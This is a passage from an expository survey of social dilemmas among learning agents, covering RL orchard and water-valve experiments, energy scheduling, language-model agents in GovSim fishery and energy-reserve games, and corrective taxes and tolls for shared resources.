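The orchard recovered because agents kept others out. In one experiment, Perolat and colleagues let only one of the twelve agents tag. That agent learned to guard a small territory, harvested sustainably there and collected more apples than the others, which depleted most of the rest of the map. The territory worked like private property because the agent that left an apple on the tree was likely to benefit from the regrowth.

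In the next experiment, all twelve agents could tag, and walls divided some of the maps into regions. Where each region had a single entrance, the first agent to learn to defend one could take most of the rewards for a long time. The others eventually caught up if the regions were equally productive, but they never did on a map with one richer region. On maps with several entrances or no walls, agents found it harder to exclude others, and learning to do so first brought no lasting advantage. Sustainability and equality can therefore conflict, which a designer who looked only at efficiency would miss.

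A Schelling diagram plots the average payoff of each of two policies against the number of agents that use one of them. Late in training, taggers earned more than non-taggers at every mix of the two, so the only equilibrium between the policies was for all twelve agents to tag. But the group did best when only five tagged. Tagging had saved the orchard from depletion, but it then became excessive because each agent gained from tagging even when more agents were tagging than the group needed.

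### Valves on a shared water supply

*A game-theoretic analysis of networked system control for common-pool resource management* (Pretorius, Makkink and colleagues, 2020) applies the same kind of diagram to an engineered system. Four agents each control a valve between a shared water treatment plant and a different sector, such as farming or industry. An open valve takes 0.025 units of water per step and earns its agent a reward. The plant starts with 0.5 units and gains a fixed amount each step. The episode ends if the plant runs dry.

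In the main comparison, the plant gained 0.055 units of water per step for up to 100 steps. If all four valves stayed open, they would together take 0.1 units per step and drain the plant in about 11 steps, delivering 1.1 units in total. If each valve stayed closed 40 per cent of the time, the water would last all 100 steps and they would deliver 6 units.

The researchers trained agents at seven refill rates with seven learning methods. In one method, the agents learned fully independently. In three others, connected agents shared information such as their observations, and in the last three they also learned what messages to send one another. Connected agents received a tenth of their neighbours' rewards in addition to their own.

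Agents generally kept their valves closed more often when water was scarcer. But at the lowest refill rate, 0.03, where restraint was most needed, the independent learners and two of the information-sharing groups failed to learn it and kept their valves closed much less often than at 0.042.

To draw the diagrams, Pretorius and colleagues sorted the trained policies into restrained ones, which kept the valve closed more than 35 per cent of the time, and greedy ones, which kept it closed less than 25 per cent of the time. They then ran groups of four with different mixes of the two. Among independent learners, two restrained and two greedy agents formed an inefficient equilibrium, while four restrained agents formed an efficient one. As in the stag hunt, once agents reached the best outcome, none could gain by switching policy alone. But the researchers considered both equilibria unstable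 because a small change in the mix might not correct itself.

Of the seven methods, only NeurComm, which uses learned messages, removed the incentive to switch from restraint to greed. When all its agents were restrained, they delivered more water than those of the other messaging methods but divided it less equally. The diagrams compare only two kinds of policy, so they can't rule out that an agent would gain from a third kind.

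### Appliances that run at the same time

Electricity prices rise with demand, so households that all run their appliances at the cheapest time can make that time expensive. *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (Perera, de Nijs and Garcia, 2026) compares agents that learn to schedule appliances for individual households with a central planner that minimizes total cost, including electricity and the inconvenience of running appliances at less convenient times. Over 130 test days, the highest cost for six independent learners was more than double the highest cost under central planning. The gap may be smaller on typical days.

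In their simplified example, two households each want to start a 10-hour task at the same hour. If both do, each pays 500 for electricity. If one waits until the other has finished, each pays only 250, but the one that waits also bears an inconvenience worth 300. Waiting lowers the combined cost from 1,000 to 800, but neither household will volunteer because its own cost would rise from 500 to 550. The price of anarchy is therefore 1,000/800, or 1.25.

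If they face the same choice every day, the households can take turns. The first to wait loses 50 today and saves 250 tomorrow, so turn-taking is an equilibrium if the discount factor is above 0.2. Each household then pays 400 on average. Sharing the hour every day is still an equilibrium, though. Perera and colleagues simulated a version where waiting is less convenient and turn-taking requires a discount factor above 0.5. The simulated populations gradually shifted towards strategies with lower costs. With a discount factor of 0.51, most populations ended up with everyone using the preferred hour, while many more learned to take turns at 0.95.

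The researchers also gave agents an extra learning reward for making a sacrifice that lowered others' prices, if their own costs and everyone else's were below average. An agent can check this from total demand and prices, without knowing what any other household wants. In the same version of the game, the extra reward led even impatient agents to take turns and cut costs by about 25 per cent. When only one side used it, both still paid less than when neither did, but the side without it could benefit more because it waited less.

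### Two agents searching for something better

Agents can also harm one another while they search for resources. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Competitive exploration in structured environments*, place two learners at one end of a line, next to a source that gives a reward of 1 per step. A source at the other end gives more, but neither agent has any information about it until reaching it. Two agents at the same source split its reward. Neither source runs out, so the harm comes entirely from sharing and from time spent travelling.

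In this game, each agent chooses a fixed exploration rate. The researchers calculated the expected payoffs exactly and let the agents adjust their rates in small steps. In one case, the better source is four steps away and yields 2.1, and the discount factor is 0.9998.

| What the agents do | Combined payoff |
|---|---|
| Both stay at the first source | 5,000 |
| Both explore | 9,357 |
| One explores and the other stays | 11,082 |
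| Both explore until one finds the better source, then the other stays | 11,362 |

When both agents explore, the nearby source often goes unused, and they must split the better one whenever both are there. Together they earn 84 per cent of what they would if one of them stayed, and each would earn more that way. Yet both exploring is an equilibrium, and agents that adjusted gradually reached it from 83 per cent of starting points.

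The result in the last row of the table requires a signal that tells one agent when the other has found the better source. With this signal, it is no longer an equilibrium for both agents to explore throughout. Instead, they search until one finds the better source, and the other does not follow. This raises their combined payoff by 21 per cent.

In most of the dilemmas that Wolfe and Plotkin identified, the agent that gave up exploring would be worse off. Where both agents explored too much, the signal resolved 45 to 100 per cent of the cases in which both would gain from a change, depending on the discount factor, but only 8 to 29 per cent of the other cases. The signal has no effect when neither agent explores, because there is no discovery to report.

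### From toy environments to real pools

The water, energy and search experiments each had a better outcome that no agent would have had reason to leave, but the agents often failed to reach it because of where they started or how they adjusted. The one-round contribution game has no such outcome, and the Q-learners cooperated only because they misjudged the value of keeping their money. A software update that improves the agents' estimates could therefore end this cooperation.

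The agents in these experiments also had more chances to learn, and more stable conditions, than they may have with real shared resources. The orchard reset after every episode, so the agents could go through hundreds of collapses before they learned to prevent one. Schaefer's pairs played a million rounds with fixed payoffs. Users of an energy reserve or a rate-limited service may get only a few attempts, and other agents will join, leave or change their software in the meantime.

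Most of these experiments also gave every agent in a group the same learning method and settings. This matters most for spontaneous coupling, which requires agents to change their behavior at nearly the same time. On a real service, agents from different developers would learn at different speeds and act at different moments. They would also be limited to the actions the operator allows. The agents in the orchard recovered only because the designers had let them remove one another, which an assistant sharing an online service with strangers normally couldn't do.

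## What language-model agents do with a shared resource

Training changed the orchard agents' behaviour after every reward, but an agent built on a language model usually keeps the same weights (the numbers set by training) for as long as it is in use. It can still react to earlier rounds if the text it reads before each decision describes them, but it keeps nothing from a bad harvest once that text is gone. Such agents therefore become restrained or aggressive mostly through what people do outside the game. Developers train the models, and users write the instructions or copy set-ups that seem to work for others.

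### Five fishers and a lake

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, built GovSim, a simulation that much of the later work starts from. In its fishery version, five copies of the same model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month, all agents choose their catches privately and at the same time. They then see what each one took and discuss it in ordinary language. The remaining fish double, up to 100 tons, but if fewer than 5 tons remain, the lake never recovers. A run lasts up to 12 months. When the lake is full, the agents can take 50 tons a month, or 10 each, without shrinking the stock.

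Restraint can benefit even a selfish agent in this game. Suppose the other four always take a tenth of the lake each. If the fifth takes 11 tons instead of 10, the lake refills only to 98. For it to return to 100 after that, the group can take only 48 tons the next month. The others take 39.2 of these, which leaves 8.8 for the fifth agent. That agent has gained 1 ton and lost 1.2, so the extra catch is worthwhile only if the agent values next month's fish at less than five sixths of this month's, or knows that the run is about to end. But if the other four try to take everything, one agent's restraint leaves no fish in the lake, so emptying it at once is also an equilibrium.

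Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models, with instructions worded to encourage neither cooperation nor greed. They ran each model five times each in the fishery and two similar settings, a pasture and a polluted river. GPT-4o did best, keeping the resource going for all 12 months in 53 per cent of runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 47 per cent, GPT-4-turbo in 40, Qwen-110B in 20 and GPT-4 in 7. Eight other models in the main comparison never lasted the full 12 months and usually exhausted the resource in the first month. Each agent gets an average of 20 units if the resource collapses immediately, compared with 120 if the group harvests at the sustainable limit throughout.

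Among the four most successful models, agents that couldn't talk overused the resource by about 22 per cent more than agents that could. Most conversations ended with an agreed limit at or below the sustainable level. When the researchers asked models to choose a catch outside any group, even the best picked a sustainable amount no more than 30 per cent of the time. The agreements were fragile. When a newcomer instructed to maximize its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents, the share of runs lasting 12 months fell from 53 to 33 per cent.

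The researchers also tried universalization, the moral test of asking what would happen if everyone did the same. They added a sentence to each agent's memory saying that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a certain amount, and groups then lasted about four months longer on average. Because that sentence also stated the sustainable limit, the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the principle from the effect of the number. Some agents may have needed the number more, since the ability to calculate the limit was closely correlated, across models, with how long groups survived.

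### What the replication added

Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues (2025) repeated the fishery experiment in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"*, with three runs per model. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo again preserved the lake, and the smaller models again emptied it within two months. Among the models they added, DeepSeek-V3 lasted all 12 months. GPT-4o-mini emptied the lake in the first month, but lasted all 12 months when given the universalization sentence.

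Agents can preserve a shared resource and still get much less from it than they could. In the replication, GPT-4o's agents never exhausted the lake, but they fished too little and caught only 71 tons each out of a possible 120. DeepSeek-V3's agents caught 119 tons each.

Curvo and colleagues then mixed models within a group. Four DeepSeek-V3 agents and one GPT-4o-mini agent preserved the lake in every run, while three DeepSeek-V3 agents and two GPT-4o-mini agents preserved it in one run out of three. With a majority of GPT-4o-mini agents, the lake was usually gone after the first harvest. The GPT-4o-mini agents often agreed to take less once the others had explained the problem, but the first discussion comes after the first harvest, when it may be too late. A majority of better agents wasn't always enough, since four GPT-4-turbo agents with one GPT-4o-mini agent lasted less than four months.

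In an inverted version of the fishery game, five housemates have to remove rubbish before it makes the house unliveable. Curvo and colleagues describe the two games as mathematically equivalent, yet eight of eleven models succeeded in every run of the rubbish game, compared with three of the same eleven in the fishery. Some groups discussed a rota, which never happened in the fishery. The researchers suggest loss aversion and familiarity with household chores as possible explanations. A model's results with one description of a commons are a poor guide to how it will treat another.

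### An energy reserve without discussion

In July 2026, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues studied agents that couldn't talk to each other. Four copies of a model each manage one user's electricity. Each user has 7.25 kilowatt-hours (kWh) to spare by day and needs 10 kWh at night. By day, the agent divides the surplus between a private battery and a reserve that all four share. At night, it can switch off up to 3 kWh of flexible demand. The battery covers what it can of the remaining demand, and the agent requests the rest from the reserve. If the requests add up to more than the reserve holds, each agent gets the same fraction of its request, and expensive grid power covers the shortfall.

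Even if all four users store their entire surplus, each still needs 2.75 kWh a night from elsewhere, for a total of 11 kWh. The reserve holds up to 60 kWh and starts at 30, where it regrows fastest under the logistic rule described earlier. Heavy use gradually reduces its capacity. In the main experiment, the researchers kept demand fixed and changed only the speed of regrowth, so that demand was 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 or 1.2 times the maximum regrowth. At a ratio of 1.2, the reserve can regrow by at most 9.17 kWh a night. The four agents could have kept it stable if each had switched off about half a kilowatt-hour of demand a night.

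Each model played ten runs of 24 rounds in every condition, and the agents didn't know how long a run would last. The table shows the reserve gap, which is the reserve's average shortfall below the level at which it regrows fastest, as a fraction of that level. A gap of 0 means the reserve never ended a round below this level, and 1 would mean it was always empty.

| Model | Ratio 1.0 | Ratio 1.1 | Ratio 1.2 | Ratio 1.2, more reasoning | Ratio 1.2, fast regrowth |
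|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0 | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Gemini-3.1-flash-lite | 0.005 | 0.24 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.63 |
| Grok-4.3 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.72 |

At a ratio of 0.8, all gaps were zero, so the agents began to drain the reserve only when demand exceeded what it could replace. At 1.2, with the standard low reasoning effort, the reserve was nearly emptied in 29 of 30 runs. The consequences came late, with more than 93 per cent of the grid power falling in the last 12 rounds. During the first 12 rounds, GPT-5.4-mini's agents requested only 4 per cent more per round than the reserve's fastest regrowth. But regrowth slows once the reserve is less than half full, so even a small excess drains it faster and faster.

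### Was it impatience?

The researchers compared these runs with two calculated benchmarks. In one, a planner chooses a single policy for all four users to give the group the best service over time. In the other, each user maximizes only its own service, and the researchers searched for an approximate equilibrium. In both, they counted a kilowatt-hour drawn from the grid as twice as bad as a kilowatt-hour of use switched off.

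With a discount factor of 0.95, both the self-interested users and the planner preserve the reserve. With a discount factor of 0.90, the self-interested users' gaps are 0.36 at a ratio of 1.1 and 0.58 at 1.2, almost exactly the same as Grok's. The other two models' gaps match discount factors between 0.90 and 0.92. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues therefore call the failure impatience rather than equilibrium play by patient users. The label describes the reserve's path, and they do not claim to have measured how the models value the future.

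The agents' instructions offer some support for this reading. The researchers told each agent to keep its own supply going throughout the run, and warned that heavy use would lower future capacity "for everyone, including you". But they also told each agent to limit the demand it switched off, without explaining how to weigh this against later service. An agent that applies this second instruction to each night separately won't give up the half kilowatt-hour that would save the reserve.

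The instructions also misleadingly described more energy as flowing in when the reserve has room, and none when it is full. This is correct only while the reserve is more than half full. A perfectly patient agent that believed the description could draw the reserve down, expecting it to refill faster. Agents saw the expected inflow for the current round but had no record of earlier rounds, so they had little chance of noticing that inflow was declining. The benchmark users had policies optimized for the exact growth rule, so they differ from the agents in what they know as well as in how patient they may be.

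Two further results are hard to explain by impatience. First, in the fast-regrowth condition, the researchers raised both regrowth and demand to keep the ratio at 1.2. Self-interested users with a discount factor of 0.90 would have had a gap of 0.19, but the models had gaps of 0.63 to 0.72. No single discount factor fits both this condition and the main ones. Second, more reasoning cut Gemini's gap from 0.46 to 0.10, while the other two models showed no significant change. Thinking for longer shouldn't make an agent care more about the future, so Gemini's original failure looks more like poor planning than impatience.

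Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that limited planning, a partial understanding of regrowth or a failure to coordinate could each produce the same pattern. Limited planning is especially plausible because two of the three models are small, inexpensive versions, and all three used low reasoning effort in the main runs. Stronger models did much better in GovSim and might here too.

### Strategies written as code

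Willis and colleagues asked models to commit to a strategy in advance, whereas the energy agents made a new decision in every round. The model describes its strategy in words, then turns it into a short program that determines whether the agent cooperates or defects in each round. The program can use the number of other agents that cooperated in earlier rounds, but not their identities. A user can inspect the program before using it. Because the model doesn't have to be called again during play, the researchers could also simulate much larger groups.

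The researchers asked Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, all with low reasoning effort, to write programs for three games. These were the contribution game with a multiplier of 2, the disaster game in which half the group must contribute, and the appropriation game with a regrowing stock, each lasting 20 rounds. Half of the requests asked for a collective strategy, using words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", and the other half for a selfish one, using words such as "opportunistic" or "self-interested". Each model wrote 512 programs of each kind for each game, 9,216 in total. The researchers measured welfare on a scale from 0 per cent, the worst possible total, to 100 per cent, the best.

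The researchers first combined collective and selfish programs from the same model in groups of 4, 16, 64 and 256, and drew 200 random groups for each mixture.

In the contribution game, welfare in groups of Claude or GPT programs fell sharply once the share of collective programs dropped to around 40 per cent. Groups of mostly selfish GPT programs came close to the worst possible result. Groups of Gemini programs did well even when every program was selfish.

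The code helps explain why the same instruction to be selfish led to nearly opposite outcomes with GPT and Gemini. The most typical selfish GPT program defects in the first round and stops cooperating for good after two consecutive rounds in which fewer than half of the others cooperated. In a group of these programs, none of them ever contributes. Gemini's selfish programs were much more likely to cooperate in the first round, which gave cooperation a chance to begin.

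In the disaster game, Claude's programs achieved high welfare when about 40 per cent of them were collective, GPT's when about 45 per cent were, and Gemini's when about 50 per cent were. When most programs were selfish, larger groups did worse. Groups with only collective programs also lost some welfare, because more agents contributed than necessary.

In the appropriation game, Gemini looked safest when groups were small, and its groups of four did well with any mixture of collective and selfish programs. In groups of 64, however, Gemini's programs achieved only 50 per cent of the possible welfare even when all of them were collective. Collective programs from Claude and GPT did well in groups of every size. A developer who tested only groups of four would have missed the problem with Gemini.

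### When users copy what works

In their last experiment, Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users, each of whom chooses a model and one of the two instructions. In every generation, the users' programs play four games in randomly formed groups. Each user then looks at one other user and may copy that user's model and instruction. The chance of copying is 50 per cent if both earned the same, and rises to at most 73 per cent if the other user earned much more. Occasionally, a user changes model or instruction at random. The table shows averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations in 100 simulations.

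| Game | Group size | Welfare | Users with the collective instruction | Most common choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 4 | 65% | 40% | Gemini, selfish (27%) |
| Contribution | 64 | 4% | 11% | GPT, selfish (65%) |
| Disaster | 4 | 57% | 18% | GPT, selfish (38%) |
| Disaster | 64 | 23% | 9% | GPT, selfish (80%) |
| Appropriation | 4 | 91% | 56% | Gemini, collective (43%) |
| Appropriation | 64 | 15% | 19% | Claude, selfish (38%) |

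Average earnings in the contribution game range from 1 to 2 units a round, so welfare of 4 per cent means that each agent earns 1.04 units. At that level, agents lose almost as much as the theory for a single round predicts. In groups of four, users earn 1.65 units.

The researchers attribute the better results of small groups to chance differences in their makeup. If half of all users choose the collective instruction, on average one in 16 groups of four consists entirely of such users. These groups earn a lot, and other users copy them. Groups of 64 almost never consist entirely of collective users, so those users share the benefits with selfish ones, who earn more.

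The incentives also change with group size, because the multiplier stays at 2. A contributor gets back half of each unit it contributes in a group of four, but only a thirty-second in a group of 64. The contribution game therefore doesn't show the effect of group size alone.

Small groups did well in the appropriation game partly because 84 per cent of users ended up with Gemini, whose selfish programs leave enough of the stock in groups of four. In the disaster game, the collective programs lost users because they tended to contribute too much. As long as more agents contribute than necessary, a user who switches to the selfish instruction avoids contributing without causing a disaster, so others copy the switch until too few contribute.

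The results barely changed when users played 16 games per generation instead of four. Making users more or less responsive to payoffs changed the numbers, but large groups still fared worse. The simulation leaves out switching costs and brand loyalty, and it assumes that users know roughly how well others are doing. Willis and colleagues present it as showing what outcome imitation leads to, not how quickly users would reach it.

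### Does more reasoning reduce cooperation?

Two studies from 2025 suggested that it does. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared reasoning models with ordinary ones from the same developers. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. In each of 100 trials, each model played one round of a contribution game with four players and a multiplier of 2. The table shows how often each model contributed.

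| Models compared | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and o1 | 96% | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash and its Thinking version | 100% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and R1 | 23% | 0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on | 99% | 93% |

The effect is very large for two developers and small for Claude. DeepSeek-V3 rarely contributed even without extended reasoning. Every row except Claude's compares two separately trained models, which may differ in more than how much they reason.

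Li and Shirado avoided this problem by having GPT-4o itself reason in steps, and its contribution rate fell from 96 per cent to 33 per cent with 15 steps. The weights were the same, so the extra steps must have caused the drop. But GPT-4o also wrote the steps, and in one example the last was to "ensure self-interest", a goal that isn't in the game's rules.

The researchers also had groups of four agents play ten rounds without telling them the number of rounds. Groups of GPT-4o agents averaged 3,932 points, while groups of o1 agents averaged 740. In groups with two of each, the o1 agents earned more than the GPT-4o agents, which responded by contributing less. The group's contribution rate ended below 50 per cent.

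In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven copies of a model play a contribution game for 15 rounds. In each round, each agent chose how many of its 20 tokens to contribute rather than keep, and whether to join a group whose members could reward and punish one another. The researchers gave the agents no goal. The four ordinary models contributed between 13.7 and 18.7 tokens on average, whereas the reasoning models o1-mini and o1-preview contributed 5.4 and 9.2. When o1-mini's agents explained their choices, they often argued that contributing nothing would maximize their own payoff.

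However, when Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues raised the reasoning effort of a single reasoning model, o3-mini, from low to medium to high, its average contribution rose from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens. Earnings per round still fell from 43.7 to 37.0 tokens, probably because the agents punished one another more. The figures for high effort and for o1-preview each come from a single run, so neither is very reliable. Still, these results are hard to reconcile with a simple rule that more reasoning means less cooperation.

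In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that recent models almost always defected in one-round dilemmas, with or without a reasoning mode, and that only the older GPT-4o often cooperated. However, they had told every agent to maximize its own points, and defecting is the correct way to do that in such a game. They also asked all but one of the models to reason step by step before answering. The exception, Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning turned off, is the clearest evidence that a recent model can defect without any written reasoning.

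The experiments suggest that the effect of reasoning depends on the agent's goal and whether restraint serves it. In a one-round contribution game, an agent that thinks carefully about its own payoff will find that it should keep its tokens. Better information had a similar effect on simple Q-learners in earlier experiments, where they stopped contributing once they could work out what each action was worth. In the energy reserve, restraint would have served the agents' long-term interest, and more reasoning made Gemini far more restrained. It didn't help GPT-5.4-mini or Grok-4.3, so this explanation rests on one model's improvement. Testing it properly would require the same model to play both kinds of game, with the same stated goal and several levels of reasoning effort. It would also require larger models, because most of the 2026 experiments used small ones and developers have since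 released much stronger systems.

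## Charging for use and paying for contributions

If restraint doesn't serve an agent's goal, an operator can change the agent's incentives. One way is a corrective charge, often called a Pigouvian tax, which makes each agent pay for the harm its last unit of use does to the others.

### What each unit should cost

In the appropriation game, agent *i* uses an amount *xᵢ* and receives *xᵢ*(1 − *X*), where *X* is total use. An extra unit from this agent lowers the value of all the units the others are using, which amount to *X* − *xᵢ*. At the optimum, total use is 1/2 and each of *n* agents uses 1/(2*n*), so the others together use

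(*n* − 1)/(2*n*)

That is the corrective charge per unit, and for ten agents it is 0.45. To check it, let the charge be *t*. Each agent then stops adding units when *xᵢ* = 1 − *X* − *t*. Summing over all agents gives *X* = *n*(1 − *t*)/(*n* + 1), which is 1/2 at the corrective charge. Without a charge, ten agents use 0.91 in total.

Welfare rises from 0.083 to 0.25 if we count the payments as a transfer. But the operator collects 0.225 of this, leaving the ten agents 0.025 between them, less than a third of what they had before. They gain from the charge only if they get the money back. If the operator returns it in equal shares, each agent recovers a tenth of whatever it pays, which weakens the incentive. The charge then has to be 0.5 per unit to have the same effect, and this is the right charge for any number of agents.

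Pigou's roads work the same way. At the optimum, half the drivers use the congestible road, and one more driver there would delay the others by half an hour in total. With a toll worth half an hour, using that road is equivalent to spending *x* + 1/2 hours, while the other road takes one hour, so the traffic splits evenly. Every driver still gives up the equivalent of one hour, in time alone or in time plus toll, so the whole gain is the toll revenue.

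For the 100 people who can drive or walk, the textbook section *Social Impact* gives a tax of 99 per driver, equal to the harm each driver does to the other 99 people. Any tax above 8 would be enough to make all of them walk, but 99 is better if some people need a car more than others. Someone who values driving at 150 would pay the tax and drive, which is good for the group because the benefit exceeds the total damage of 100. The textbook also notes that people who want to drive may not accept the tax, and that the harm is hard to estimate when it falls on distant places or future years.

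For contributions, the charge becomes a subsidy. In the contribution game with a constant return, an agent that pays in one unit gets back *k*/*n*, so it needs at least

1 − *k*/*n*

per unit before contributing costs it nothing. With six agents and a multiplier of 2, that is two thirds of a unit. Paying it to all six costs 4 units, and the group gains 6. The operator can raise the money with a fixed fee of two thirds from every agent, as long as no agent can avoid the fee by leaving.

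### Wrong estimates and unequal agents

To set the charge in advance, the operator has to know how quickly the resource gets worse with use and how much the agents would use at the optimum. The table shows what happens to ten agents in the appropriation game when the operator's estimate is wrong.

| Charge per unit | Total use | Share of the best welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 33% |
| 0.225 | 0.70 | 83% |
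| 0.45 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 0.675 | 0.30 | 83% |
| 0.90 | 0.09 | 33% |

A charge that is 50% too high or too low still recovers most of the loss, so a rough estimate is much better than none. But a charge twice the right size leaves the group no better off than no charge.

A single rate may also be wrong when agents differ. Suppose a unit in the idle pool is worth 1 to agent A and 0.8 to agent B. The best outcome is for A to use half the pool and B to use nothing, for a welfare of 0.25. Without a charge, welfare is 0.20, and the best uniform charge, 0.225 per unit, raises it only to about 0.22. To reach the optimum, the operator would have to charge B at least 0.3 per unit to keep it out. It would have to charge A nothing, because A would then be the only user and would harm no one else. This problem disappears when every agent is small, because a unit of use then does the same harm whoever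 adds it.

### Tolls that create a bad equilibrium

Large agents cause a second problem when they choose among several resources. If *k* agents use a resource and each has a delay of *c*(*k*), the corrective toll is

(*k* − 1)[*c*(*k*) − *c*(*k* − 1)]

as Chandan, Paccagnan and Marden (2019), in *When Smoothness is Not Enough*, write it. This is the delay that one agent adds for the other *k* − 1. With this toll the optimum is always an equilibrium, so the price of stability is 1. The toll can also make a bad outcome stable.

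In a variation on the earlier example with three agents, each agent can use either its own main resource and its own spare, or the other two agents' main resources and the next agent's spare. The delay at a main resource is twice its number of users, and the delay at a spare equals its number of users. Without tolls, the only equilibrium is for each agent to use its own main resource and spare, with a delay of 3 each.

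With the toll added, if all three agents have taken the longer option, each has a delay of 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 and pays tolls of 4, for a total of 13. An agent that went back to its own pair would share its main resource with both other agents and its spare with one. Its delay would drop to 8, but its tolls would rise to 5, leaving the total at 13. It has no reason to switch, so the group can stay at three times the optimal delay.

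This factor of 3 is the worst possible with linear delays, according to *Optimal Taxes in Atomic Congestion Games* (Paccagnan, Chandan and colleagues, 2019). The paper compares the price of anarchy under several kinds of toll, for delays that rise at most linearly, quadratically or with the fourth power of the load.

| Toll | Linear | Square | Fourth power |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.50 | 9.58 | 268 |
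| Corrective | 3.00 | 13.00 | 391 |
| Best fixed toll, local | 2.15 | 5.33 | 89 |
| Best toll that varies with load, local | 2.01 | 5.10 | 55 |
| Earlier toll that uses global information | 2 | 5 | 52 |

An operator can calculate a local toll from the resource's delay function alone. A global toll may also require knowledge of the whole network and of what every user wants from it. The last two rows differ only slightly, so this extra information improves the worst case very little. A local toll is more practical for an operator whose agents arrive, leave and change their plans.

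The table describes worst cases with a limited number of agents. With very many small agents, the corrective toll makes every equilibrium optimal. Another reason not to dismiss the toll comes from *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* (Hill, Collins and Brown, 2026), which proves that in any game that reaches the worst-case ratio, every agent is indifferent between its choice at the bad equilibrium and its choice at the optimum. In the example, both choices cost 13. A tiny discount on an agent's own pair would make it switch, and the other two would then gain by switching too.

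Only the most extreme cases have to be fragile in this way, though. If the delay at every resource equals its number of users, as in the original version of the example, an agent on the longer option faces a combined delay and toll of 7, which would rise to 8 if it switched back alone. The group's outcome is then worse than the best possible by a factor of 2.5, and a tiny discount would not make any agent switch.

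### Prices for a fixed capacity

When a resource has a hard limit, the right price is the amount that one more unit of capacity would add to the best possible total. In the example from Courcoubetis and Dimakis, all the agents queued for a limited supply of good jobs that paid 2, although other jobs paid 1 without a wait. Together they earned 2 per hour, when 3 was possible.

One more good job per hour would move an agent from a job paying 1 to one paying 2, so the capacity is worth 1 per job. If the platform charges a fee of 1 for each good job, both kinds pay 1 after the fee and agents have no reason to wait. Half the agents take the good jobs, half take the others, and total earnings rise to 3. The platform collects 1 of this and the agents keep 2, as much as they earned before, because the fee replaces the time they used to lose in the queue, which nobody else could use.

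A price also separates agents that value a task differently, which a queue can't do. In the crowdsourcing example, unskilled agents, for whom a task was worth 1, crowded out skilled ones, for whom it was worth 100. A fee slightly above 1 would make the unskilled agents leave, and the total would rise from just under 2 to 100 per hour. Any fee between 1 and 100 would work, so the platform wouldn't need to know the values precisely. It could start with a low fee and raise it while a queue remained.

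This kind of sorting treats a unit of payoff as equally important for every agent. When assistants act for users with different budgets, a high bid may come from a rich user with a trivial task.

### Taxing resources that can fail

A tax can also reduce the risk that a shared resource collapses. In the earlier example of a pool that fails with probability *X*², ten users accept a failure risk of 42 per cent, when the best level for the group is 17 per cent. If they pay a tax *t* on each unit whether or not the pool fails, the risk becomes

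(1 − *t*)*n*/(2*n* + 4)

A tax of 0.6 brings use down to the best level. But if the ten users weigh losses twice as heavily as gains, a tax of one third is enough, partly because the tax makes a failure a bigger loss for them. A tax of 0.6 would then lower the risk of failure to 9 per cent and leave the pool underused.

Hota and Sundaram show that a higher tax always reduces use if the return per unit falls as more people use the resource. They found no such guarantee for resources with network effects, such as file-sharing systems, where the resource becomes more valuable as more people use it. Use can then rise with the tax or jump, and there may be no tax rate that leads to the best level of use.

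A tax can increase use even when there is only one user, if that user gives almost no weight to losses. Suppose the return on each unit is 1 + *x* when the user puts in *x*, and the pool again fails with probability *x*². Without a tax, the user chooses about 0.64. A tax of 1 per unit leaves a return of only *x* per unit, so the user has to put in more to earn much. The user then chooses about 0.71, which raises the risk of failure from 41 to 50 per cent.

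Charging users different rates can also backfire. Hota and Sundaram found that among users who are equally averse to losses, unequal rates lead to higher use than a uniform rate with the same average. An operator that offsets discounts for some customers with higher rates for others may therefore have a more fragile service.

### Writing the agents' payoffs directly

An engineer who builds all the agents can skip the money and write the charge into each agent's payoff. Under the marginal-contribution rule, an agent's payoff is welfare with the agent present minus welfare without it. In the appropriation game this comes to

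*xᵢ*(1 − *xᵢ* − 2*Y*)

where *Y* is what the others use. An agent gains from an extra unit only as long as total use is below 1/2, so every equilibrium is optimal. The engineer doesn't need to estimate a charge in advance, but each agent has to know how much the others are using.

Other games can still have bad equilibria under this rule. Suppose two agents choose locations to monitor, and a location counts once however many agents watch it. Locations A and B are worth 1 each. The first agent can watch either, but the second can watch only A. If the first agent settles on A, the second can add nothing and the first gains nothing by moving to B, so the group gets 1 instead of 2.

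The engineer can remove this equilibrium by giving each agent half of a location's value when both watch it. The second agent then joins the first at A, which cuts the first agent's payoff to 0.5, and the first agent moves to B. But a rule that improves the worst equilibrium can make the best one worse. If the first agent can watch only A, and the second can watch A or a location worth 0.4, the second chooses A, where its half is worth 0.5. The group then gets 1, whereas it would get 1.4 under the marginal-contribution rule.

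Chandan and colleagues compared such rules on 100,000 randomly generated welfare functions with diminishing returns. On average, the rules they computed to protect against the worst equilibrium lowered the price of anarchy by a factor of 1.144 compared with marginal contribution. Chandan and colleagues do not settle how this affects the best equilibrium. Marginal contribution is probably the better choice if the agents can start from a good outcome or a coordinator can suggest one.

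### Agents that can't see one another

These rules usually assume that each agent can observe what the others have chosen. *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games* (Singh and Brown, 2026) examines what a designer can guarantee when some agents can't observe others' choices. In monitoring games like the one above, the best rule guarantees 63 per cent of the optimum when every agent can observe all the others, a price of anarchy of about 1.58. If even one agent can't observe one other, no rule can guarantee more than half the optimum, so the price of anarchy is at least 2.

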